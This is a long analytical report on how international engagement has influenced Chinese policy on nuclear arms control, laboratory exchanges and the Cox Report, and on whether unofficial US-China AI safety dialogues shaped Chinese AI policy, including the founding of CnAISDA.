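Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, wanted to know why China sometimes cooperated when doing so didn't increase its military or economic power. China suited the question because it was relatively new to international institutions, as Olson (2012) notes in a review of Johnston's book. Johnston describes three ways that belonging to a group can change what a country does.

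In mimicry, officials who don't yet know how to behave in an institution copy its other members. If Chinese officials did this, we would expect China to have adopted the outward forms of arms control before anyone in Beijing had worked out what China could gain from them. When China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, for example, it needed people who could write technical papers and answer other delegations, whether or not they favoured disarmament.

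Social influence works through praise and shame. An official may support a treaty he thinks is bad for China because he doesn't want China to be the country that wrecked it. If this drives Chinese policy, China should cooperate more as a measure gains supporters and as Chinese resistance becomes more conspicuous.

Persuasion changes what officials believe, so a persuaded official should argue for the measure at home and keep to it when no foreigner is watching. Johnston's main example is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security meeting of Asian and Pacific governments, where Chinese diplomats were at first suspicious of multilateral talks but gradually came to defend them.

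Scholars had usually counted a state as socialised only once it had absorbed the group's norms. As Foot points out in another review, Johnston also counts cooperation by people who haven't changed their minds. This broader definition makes influence easier to find, but cooperation of this kind may stop when others are no longer watching.

### The test ban and the landmine protocol

Johnston argues that China signed the test ban mainly because of social influence, so he has to show that self-interest was not enough. The treaty put China at a disadvantage because China had carried out 45 nuclear tests (46 by a recent count), compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. China also failed to get the other nuclear powers to pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and it gave up its demand for a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Johnston finds no reward or threat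 large enough to explain these concessions. He argues that Chinese leaders didn't want to be blamed for blocking a treaty that most of the world supported.

*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University paper sympathetic to Beijing, supports this reading. According to the paper, China suspended testing late in the talks partly to reassure other countries that it would sign on time, and partly to show that it was adapting to a global trend towards cooperation.

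But China had also finished the tests it most wanted. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) records that it carried out one or two a year during the negotiations. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recalls a senior Chinese weapons scientist telling him in 1994 that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more tests. Those tests helped China design warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. The last test was on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before China signed the treaty.

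Concern for its reputation therefore better explains why China accepted a lasting limit than when it did so. The limit still has some effect. Hecker doubts that China can field warheads much more sophisticated than those it tested in the 1990s.

The landmine protocol of 1996 is weaker evidence. It requires, among other things, that mines be detectable with ordinary equipment. China had large stocks of mines that failed this requirement, but it accepted the protocol and used an option to delay compliance for up to nine years. It did not join the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines completely. Social influence would explain the difference, because powerful states such as the United States, Russia and India also stayed out of the Ottawa Treaty. But the protocol also restricted the Chinese army much less than a ban would have, which would explain the difference equally well.

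*US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford 2026) quotes an American under secretary of state who said in February 2026 that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and tried to conceal them. If this is true, Chinese leaders cared about appearing to observe the test ban but had not been persuaded firmly enough that testing was wrong to stop doing it in secret. Hecker treats the claim as unconfirmed.

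### American pressure and rewards

Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* examines China's exports of nuclear and missile technology between 1980 and 2004. Beijing once criticised international efforts to stop such exports but later supported them, with some reservations. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book, Medeiros gives American diplomacy a "significant and enduring role" in this change.

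China twice promised to limit nuclear or missile exports when the United States made a specific request and had something China wanted. In 1997 China promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the United States moved to put into effect a civilian nuclear trade agreement frozen since 1985. In 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the United States waived sanctions over past sales. Neither promise shows that Chinese officials had come to see the exports as dangerous, and some missile assistance to Pakistan and Iran continued.

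American policy could also make China less cooperative. Medeiros's chapter "Negative feedback" is about American missile defences, which threatened to make China's small nuclear force less useful.

Medeiros's account therefore explains the export promises better, while Johnston's better explains the test ban, where there was no comparable bargain. China's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 fits both accounts, because after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 Beijing wanted both to repair its image and to regain trade and technology.

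American pressure did not always work, even when the reward was large. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration tied China's trade terms to its human rights record, but the policy failed because the Communist Party was much less willing to give up control over dissent than a contract in Iran.

### The laboratory exchanges

Approval and pressure work only if some people in China understand what foreigners are asking for. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s were an attempt to work with such people directly.

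Chinese and American nuclear scientists began meeting in the 1970s. In July 1978 a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos. One of its members, the physicist Yang Fujia, spent the next 16 years arranging further visits. He got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into China's test site at Lop Nur, which no Westerner had seen before. A group he invited in 1990 included three people whom the Chinese knew to be associated with American intelligence. What the visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association.

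Hecker went to China in 1994 because the collapse of the Soviet Union had made him worry about poorly guarded nuclear material. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory in Beijing, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". In October he visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs the country's warheads. His hosts were candid about many things, but he learned only much later that CAEP had conducted a nuclear test the week of his visit.

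The State Department had approved a formal programme that July. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. Scientists from Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, met colleagues from CAEP and the civilian institute. Government officials did not take part in the exchanges, but six American agencies supervised them. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, describes the programme from the inside, as the manager of Sandia's China projects. Her account and Hecker's show what each side was willing to do:

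| Subject | What happened |
|---|---|
| Guarding and counting nuclear material | Joint demonstration near Beijing in summer 1998. China supplied the site, the material and measuring equipment; the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software |
| Export controls | Workshop in August 1997 on how American scientists help their government decide what to restrict |
| Modelling how particles spread in the air, to help detect tests | Joint project from June 1997 |
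| Comparing seismic signals from mines, to tell blasting from nuclear tests | Two Chinese institutes declined in 1996, one for fear of revealing the size of past tests |
| Electronic locks against unauthorised use of a weapon | Chinese specialists had asked Agnew for help in the early 1980s; Washington refused |
| Chinese visit to the Nevada test site | Washington refused in 1994 |
| Basic physics and weapon safety | CAEP was interested, but American officials kept the programme to arms control and the protection of materials |

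The Chinese and American governments were most willing to cooperate on guarding nuclear material, which required little of them and revealed few secrets. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons would have reduced the risk of an unauthorised explosion, but American officials said the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibited helping China with them.

### What changed in practice

The clearest changes came in China's civilian nuclear industry. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long visits to American laboratories to study safeguards, the methods for ensuring that nobody diverts nuclear material. According to Hecker, these specialists laid the foundation for China's own system and introduced material accounting at its two nuclear power plants. These changes can be traced to the visits, though China was also working with the International Atomic Energy Agency and would have needed some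 such system anyway.

The export-control workshop took place in the same week that China's cabinet issued new rules on nuclear exports, so despite the close timing it can't have shaped the text. It may have helped with enforcement. Eighteen CAEP scientists attended, and one concluded that the Chinese government "has to listen to us" on which technologies matter, but Prindle doesn't say whether the government did.

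In unofficial workshops after 2004, Hecker raised the danger of terrorists obtaining nuclear material. His Chinese colleagues first replied that this was not a problem in China, and it took several visits and workshops to convince them otherwise. Before the 2008 Olympics, Chinese agencies and American laboratories improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. This looks like persuasion, because the experts changed their minds before the government acted. But any Olympic host has strong reasons to prevent an attack, and CAEP's Hu Side had already raised the subject with Hecker in January 2004.

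Much less is known about China's weapons sites. Hecker writes in one place that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, and in another that he is unsure how much the weapons complex adopted. The second statement is safer to rely on because American laboratories lost direct contact with CAEP in 1999. Hecker also took part in much of the work he is judging.

China also learned things from these contacts that had nothing to do with safety. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors most wanted to learn how American laboratories recruit people and organise research. CAEP later reorganised itself in a similar way, and the science behind China's arsenal is now much stronger.

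### How the Cox Report ended the exchanges

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee soon extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held details of the W88, a modern American warhead. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved its report unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public version, released on 25 May 1999, said China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads. Beijing's spokesman denied this, saying China had "never stolen any nuclear secrets" from any country, according to the Arms Control Association.

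Beijing's denial of espionage is hard to believe. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence for the US government and concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. The panel thought China had used the information to guide its own designs more than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to assess the benefits of scientific contact alongside the risks.

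The committee alleged that China used the exchanges to steal secrets, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Marco Di Capua responds in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls were in place from the start. The CIA learned of the W88 leak in 1995, before the workshops began in 1996, which supports his defense. This timing does not rule out leaks during the looser visits of the previous 17 years, but nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

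Di Capua's paper is part of a critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues that faulted the Cox Report for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. The exchanges had stopped by then. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the American laboratories for several years.

In late 2003 the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, Linton Brooks, offered to resume cooperation. The Chinese general in charge of warhead research said Washington would first have to state in writing that the earlier exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get agreement to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the programme never resumed.

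The second condition concerned reputation within China. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and some concluded that their celebrated bomb designers had copied others' work. Hu Side told Hecker that the report had damaged him and the general personally. Concern for reputation, which had helped bring China into the test ban, now kept Chinese scientists away from American ones.

Some work continued through civilian institutes. In 2016 a national training centre for nuclear security opened in Beijing as a result of an agreement with the Obama administration. CAEP kept cooperating with Russia's weapons laboratories. As far as Hecker can tell from Russian sources, this cooperation seldom covered the protection of materials or other safety subjects.

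### Why Soviet scientists had more influence

Soviet scientists sometimes achieved much more through contact with Americans. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista traces several Soviet decisions to networks of scientists and doctors who worked across the Cold War divide. In 1986, for example, a private American group put seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site with help from Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing the year before and wanted to show that outsiders could verify a test ban.

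The Chinese scientists had no comparable access to their country's leaders. CAEP answered to a military commission, and Yang Fujia advised Hecker to keep scientific and official business strictly apart. This separation made contact possible, because CAEP's director could approve foreign visits by scientists himself. But it also meant that a scientist who changed his mind had to convince a general before the idea could reach China's leaders. China also had no leader like Gorbachev, who was looking for ways to remake his country's security policy.

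The Americans also had less to offer China than they had offered Russia. After 1991 Russian laboratories could barely pay their staff, and the United States financed much of the work to secure their nuclear material. The Chinese programme involved no payments. Russian scientists worked with the Americans as equals. Chinese scientists had more to learn, so officials in Washington worried more about revealing sensitive information to them.

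*The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011) finds that such cooperation succeeds when officials set the goals and find the money, and scientists build trust and plan the details. In the Chinese programme, officials also controlled the details. Hecker thinks this made the Americans lose their close ties with Chinese weapons scientists even before the Cox Report. But a programme with less official control might have ended sooner, given what the Cox committee later alleged.

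### Did engagement fail?

Critics of engagement usually mean something much broader than safeguards training. In a 2018 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the former American officials Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner argued that policies built on hopeful expectations had "failed to change China in the ways we intended or hoped", as quoted by WestExec, a consultancy. According to ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?*, their main examples were that economic liberalisation had not opened up China's politics and that Beijing had not accepted a US-led security order.

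Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*, replies that this misstates American governments' aims. He quotes Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, saying in 1997 that political progress in China would be gradual at best and was "by no means inevitable". Officials expected trade to make Chinese society more open, but most did not expect it to bring democracy, and they seldom made human rights a priority.

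In 1997, President Clinton set out standards for the success of engagement. He hoped it would draw China into security partnerships, open trade, arms control, the fight against terrorism and crime, and commitments on the environment and human rights. Johnston argues that by 2019 China had moved towards international rules in nearly all of these areas, with human rights the clear exception.

Johnston has the stronger argument about the aims of engagement, but the record is more mixed than his summary suggests. Clinton also called change in China "inevitable" and compared it to the fall of the Berlin Wall. Voters who heard that could reasonably have expected more than lower tariffs. A 2019 opinion piece in The Japan Times replying to Johnston describes a common American view that engagement made China "richer but not freer".

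Johnston writes that engagement "has been associated with" greater Chinese support for international rules. Such a broad comparison can't show that engagement caused this support, because China might have joined many of the same agreements anyway for the benefits they bring a large trading country. The specific cases in *Social States* and *Reluctant Restraint* are better evidence of influence.

Johnston also asks what would have happened without engagement. His critics imagine that the United States would have prepared for rivalry 20 years earlier. He describes a scenario in which China, shut out of world markets, arms faster and helps North Korea and Iran get nuclear weapons. Nobody can test either scenario, but China's worst behaviour on nuclear exports did come before it had joined most of the agreements.

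The failure to make China democratic is weak evidence about whether engagement can reduce global catastrophic risk, because American scientists helped China account for its nuclear material while the Communist Party stayed firmly in power.

### When contact worked, and whether it still could

In the cases where outsiders probably made a difference, China could comply without giving up much, had experts who could take the idea to decision-makers, and cared what some foreign audience thought. The test ban met all three conditions once China had finished its tests. Guarding nuclear material met the first two.

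China would have to give up more for nuclear arms control now than in the 1990s, when it was content with a small arsenal, so it has more reason to refuse. Over the past decade it has begun a large build-up, and the US government expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) observes that China has stayed reluctant to join American and Russian limits even as its forces have grown closer to theirs. Beijing can reply that the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads. Measures against accidents and theft, which would require China to give up less, are still more promising than a limit on numbers.

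China has many more arms-control experts than it once did. In 1998 its specialists dealt with officials mostly through personal relationships, by Prindle's account. CAEP now has a centre for strategic studies, and the head of its arms-control division once held visiting appointments at Stanford. But these experts are harder for foreigners to meet, because the Chinese government severely restricted their travel after 2013. Hecker had to hold his workshops in China as a result. He also cites a 2020 review in which Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory found that semi-official nuclear talks improved mutual understanding but did not produce lasting changes in policy.

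Reputational pressure on China has changed the most. In the early 1990s China was a newcomer trying to repair its standing after Tiananmen, and American approval mattered a great deal to it. It now has more international support. Johnston cites an analysis of 2015 UN General Assembly votes that placed the vast majority of members closer to China than to the United States. Criticism from Washington alone is therefore less likely to embarrass Beijing than it was in 1996. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a demand shared by most developing countries, because it now presents itself as their partner.

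## Whether unofficial dialogues have influenced Chinese AI policy

Chinese and Western experts have talked about AI far more often than their governments have. Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, while American and Chinese officials held only one AI dialogue before 2026. Some participants believe the unofficial talks changed what governments did. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), also claims that statements from such talks "have informed" official negotiations.

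The best-documented case is the founding of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Foreign contact very probably shaped it, but the most important contact was a government summit.

### Three series of talks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, deal with catastrophic risk. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS. Each meeting has produced a joint statement:

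| Meeting | What the statement asked for | Some of the people who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance to prevent uncontrolled development of frontier AI | The four founders; Zeng Yi; Max Tegmark of MIT |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No development of AI that can copy or improve itself on its own, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Fu Ying; Xue Lan; the head of Zhipu; ByteDance's head of research |
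| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries; safety guarantees from developers; research on how to verify them | Fu, Xue and Zeng; scientists from Zhipu, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Anthropic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring; red lines that an international body helps to verify; AI designed to be safe from the start | Hinton and 20 others, including Fu |
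| London, April 2026 | Tests before release, and delays where needed, under a legal compact; limits on who can use dangerous capabilities; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | The four founders |

Earlier statements dealt mainly with AI that deceives people or escapes their control, but the one from the London meeting dealt mainly with criminals and terrorists who use AI. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that groups with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. Both governments already say they fear this kind of misuse, so they are more likely to agree on addressing it, but it would then be harder to tell whether IDAIS had influenced them.

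The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The centre's Xiao Qian said in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), that Brookings proposed the dialogue to Fu Ying, who leads the Tsinghua centre, after a session on AI at a forum in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, feared that if the two countries built military AI without talking, they could misread each other and end up in a conflict neither wanted.

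AI safety has also come up in a third series, on the digital economy, where the talks are mostly about trade. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs the series with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, produced the Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The agreement calls on both countries to set up a high-level dialogue, protected from "bilateral pressures", in which leading laboratories and safety experts would discuss loss of control of AI. It also calls on them not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres.

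The same document recommends looser controls on chips and rare earths. The Chinese delegation included the head of a fund, a semiconductor industry representative and several professors of technology and trade. Their support for a dialogue on loss of control suggests that concern about it has spread beyond the scientists who attend IDAIS, although one or two insistent participants can get a sentence into a document like this.

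### How a session runs

Former officials often consult their old colleagues before they meet the other side. In May 2024 an American group that included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, went to Thailand for talks on military AI. The group had already discussed its plans with Pentagon officials and was due to report back afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

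Participants in that series work through invented cases. In one, set between the imaginary countries Green-Land and Blue-Land, a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. A former senior American official said the exercise was an "eye-opener" for the Chinese side, which had preferred to discuss general principles. Nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the country responsible had already shown how it tests its weapons. The group later drafted standards for testing and for investigating accidents.

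Some sessions go badly. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a 75% safety level. The Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25% risk of an accident. He asked in reply what would be lost, "One dead American?", though he may have been joking.

Participants spend much of their time on vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so two people can agree that AI should be *anquan* but have different dangers in mind. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams therefore published a glossary in August 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared the definitions each government's own agencies had published and did not try to settle on shared ones.

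IDAIS meetings centre on a joint statement. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists discussed research and regulation on the first day and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but they would probably have done so out of politeness whether or not they meant to act.

During the Shanghai meeting, Hinton also met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's account, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen calls AI a strategic priority for the city's development before he turns to governance. The scientists clearly have access to important officials, but it is harder to find out what the officials do afterwards.

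The former official in the Thailand group said Americans can brief their old colleagues "over a beer", and he hoped the Chinese participants did something similar. He also assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. This didn't bother him, because an intelligence report might get their ideas to Beijing faster, though it could also include things they had not meant to share.

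R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings talks, defends them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) on the grounds that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Deniability helps diplomacy but makes influence harder to measure, since a government that adopts an idea from the talks has no reason to say where it came from.

### How China got its AI safety institute

The main source on CnAISDA's founding is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. According to the study, a few well-connected Chinese experts took up an idea from abroad, adapted it to Chinese politics and won the government's support.

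A rival account is that Beijing wanted a seat in international talks and created the least demanding body that would get it one. Singer and colleagues accept much of this, and think the government gave its backing mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. It is still disputed how much the experts and their foreign contacts contributed.

Fu had led work on a set of AI principles by 2019 that called for AI to be controllable, and in 2021 a committee chaired by Xue called for AI always to remain under human control. They can't have got the idea from the two 2023 statements with which accounts of the dialogues' influence usually start. In May of that year, Zeng Yi and other Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the first IDAIS statement followed in October. Singer and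 colleagues make the smaller claim that joining famous foreign scientists made the subject more respectable in China. That is plausible, but Beijing could have wanted a part in international discussions of AI either way.

The next development is better evidence of foreign influence. In November 2023 Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and, despite objections, invited China. A Chinese vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). China signed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes.

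Singer and colleagues report that leading Chinese experts wanted a counterpart to the AI safety institutes after the first ones were set up abroad. Several of them welcomed the idea at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024, in response to comments from Tegmark. The model was almost certainly foreign, but it came from the Bletchley summit, a meeting of governments, rather than from unofficial talks. Those talks may still have helped by introducing the Chinese experts to people such as Tegmark, who had signed the first IDAIS statement.

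Several Chinese groups then competed to become the institute. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In a speech at the UN in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA received five months later. Zeng may have helped choose the name, or he may have heard that officials had already chosen it.

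The international network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not one of the network's ten members, though some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting. CnAISDA launched in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the event. Fu announced there that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of the other countries' institutes.

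### A seat abroad, or something more

CnAISDA appears to be structured for foreign talks. It joins eight existing organisations: Tsinghua and Peking universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, two Shanghai laboratories, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. By mid-2025 it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. Its website was only in English and described its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutes.

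The association's network structure is weaker evidence that it was created to impress foreigners, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. The structure also spared Beijing from choosing a winner among the competing groups. One of the ministry bodies, CCID, has little connection to AI and may have been included to represent industrial development. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

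The delay in founding CnAISDA is harder to explain if Beijing wanted only a seat at international meetings. The best time to found an institute would have been before the San Francisco meeting, but CnAISDA was founded three months after it. Competition between Chinese experts explains the delay fairly well. DigiChina suggests another possibility, that officials feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

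The document at CnAISDA's launch also suggests that the Chinese government wanted more than to attend international meetings. It called for scientific agreement on red lines, and for early warning about AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". A blander text would have been enough to attend, since catastrophic risk was getting less attention at these meetings by early 2025. When France and India announced their institutes that January, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control, and in Paris US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

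IDAIS had already covered these subjects. The Beijing statement was about red lines, and the Venice sessions covered early-warning thresholds and AI safety institutes. The statement from Venice, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), called on states to encourage such institutes. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng all signed it five months before the Paris launch. This is the clearest sign that an unofficial dialogue influenced CnAISDA.

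This is only evidence of influence on wording, though, and the wording differs between the two language versions. The English version of the launch document refers to setting early-warning "thresholds", which implies that someone will measure a model against a limit, while the Chinese version refers only to giving early warning. Both versions also put the UN at the centre of global governance, as Chinese diplomats do. In an article on the launch, Fu also disputed her foreign colleague Bengio's warnings about open-source AI, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find.

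There is no public account of who in the government approved the plan for CnAISDA or what convinced them. If the experts persuaded Beijing of anything, it was at this step. Fu said that CnAISDA had "government support" but did not name a department. Singer and colleagues think the department may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency.

Foreign contact therefore probably gave the Chinese experts a model and some of their vocabulary, while officials accepted the plan because representation abroad required little of them. This looks like copying and a wish for approval, two of the kinds of influence that Johnston described in arms control. Showing persuasion would take evidence that officials began to demand something of Chinese developers because of what the experts told them.

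### What happened after the launch

Singer and colleagues identified the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, and the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about AI-assisted weapons. So CnAISDA speaks to Chinese audiences as well as foreign ones, although hosting a session doesn't oblige anyone to act.

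Singer and colleagues also point to a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders. The session's official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, signed none of the first three IDAIS statements. In July 2025 he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. China's leaders therefore seem to hear from at least one expert outside the IDAIS circle.

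A year later Xi spoke publicly about loss of control. DigiChina's *Forum* describes this as his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI, but questions whether he meant what foreign safety researchers mean. The day before Xi spoke, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had used a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. If the phrase did come from international discussions, its meaning may have changed, much as happened with New York's algorithm directory when Chinese regulators looked at it.

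IDAIS may have had more effect on laboratories than on ministries. Two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Venice statement in September 2024, and in July 2025 the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting and published its risk framework. The timing is consistent with influence, these contacts could have carried ideas into the laboratory, and the laboratory did more than adopt new language. But Western companies had already published similar frameworks, and Concordia AI helped write this one, so the laboratory could have produced it without IDAIS. Foreign ideas clearly influenced the framework, but it is unclear which contact introduced them.

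Zhipu is a more doubtful case. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. It was the only Chinese company to sign there; 01.AI and MiniMax signed in 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. It is unclear whether IDAIS influenced Zhipu's decision. ByteDance's head of research signed the same red lines, but ByteDance never joined the Seoul commitments. Zhipu may have joined because it was already inclined to sign such statements.

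### The claim about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Colin Kahl, who led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, told the Brookings webinar that the participants had already agreed on this principle and were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed it.

Brookings reported the agreement reached in the talks in April 2024, seven months before the presidents spoke, so nobody made up the connection afterwards. The talks also had a plausible route to officials through Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, and Fu, who had been a vice minister of foreign affairs.

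But many other people had the same idea. Around the time of the presidents' 2023 summit, experts told Breaking Defense that keeping AI out of nuclear command could be a point of agreement, and China was already showing signs of interest. Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) reports that Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested the same commitment in February 2024 because it was "not a huge sacrifice". Officials in either country could have got the idea from any of these sources, or thought of it themselves.

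The talks are more likely to have reassured each government that the other would agree. That reassurance would be useful, because a diplomat might not dare to propose the idea without it. Only the officials who prepared the statement could confirm that the talks had this effect.

At the same webinar, Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, made the stronger claim that the progress on nuclear weapons came from the glossary. But the experts had already agreed on the principle by April 2024, four months before the glossary came out. Its first six terms, which include "lethality" and "autonomy", have no special connection to nuclear command.

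An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks went further, saying that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the 2023 summit without unofficial dialogues. Yet Biden had made AI one of his main issues that year, and Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre recalls that by September 2023 everyone in international security was talking about it. The summit produced only a promise of future talks. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) notes that it ended without a concrete agreement on AI, despite rumours of one.

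### Why the evidence is weak

Most of the evidence comes from people who took part in, organised or funded the talks. They know what was said, but they have an interest in believing it mattered, so their admissions of limited progress are more informative than their claims of success. Xiao told the webinar that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had met their original aims but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress. She and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly". Even the Carnegie study is not entirely independent, because Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement.

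The meetings are also private, so outsiders usually see only the agreed text. They cannot tell from it whether a Chinese participant changed her mind, repeated an official position or kept quiet about an objection. When an official later uses an idea discussed at a meeting, the notes that could show where it came from are not public.

The dialogues involve many of the same people. Of the 12 people from mainland Chinese institutions who signed the Venice statement, eight had signed the Beijing one six months earlier. All four who signed at Oxford also signed both later statements. Fu leads the Tsinghua side of the Brookings talks, signed three IDAIS statements and announced CnAISDA. If she influenced Chinese policy, it would be very hard to tell which dialogue, if any, was responsible. The funders overlap too. The Berggruen Institute has paid for the Brookings talks and helped host IDAIS in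 Venice.

Failures are much harder to find than successes, because organisers publish agreed statements and glossaries but have little reason to publish the proposals that officials ignored. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, says that some rounds feel as though they make no progress and that others move forward suddenly. With 12 dialogues and dozens of proposals, one apparent success would not be surprising even if the dialogues had no influence.

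Organisers could make their claims of influence easier to test while keeping the dialogues private. Before each round, they could give an independent researcher a sealed list of what they hoped officials would do. Some years later, the researcher would open it and count how many of the proposals officials had acted on. The IDAIS statements already allow a rough version of this test. For example, the London statement calls on governments to set thresholds for cyberattack capabilities that would trigger tests and delay a model's release, and to put those thresholds in a legal compact. If China adopts that combination, and officials or drafters say they took it from the scientists, IDAIS will have a much stronger claim to influence than it has now.

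## What government talks on AI and nuclear risk have produced

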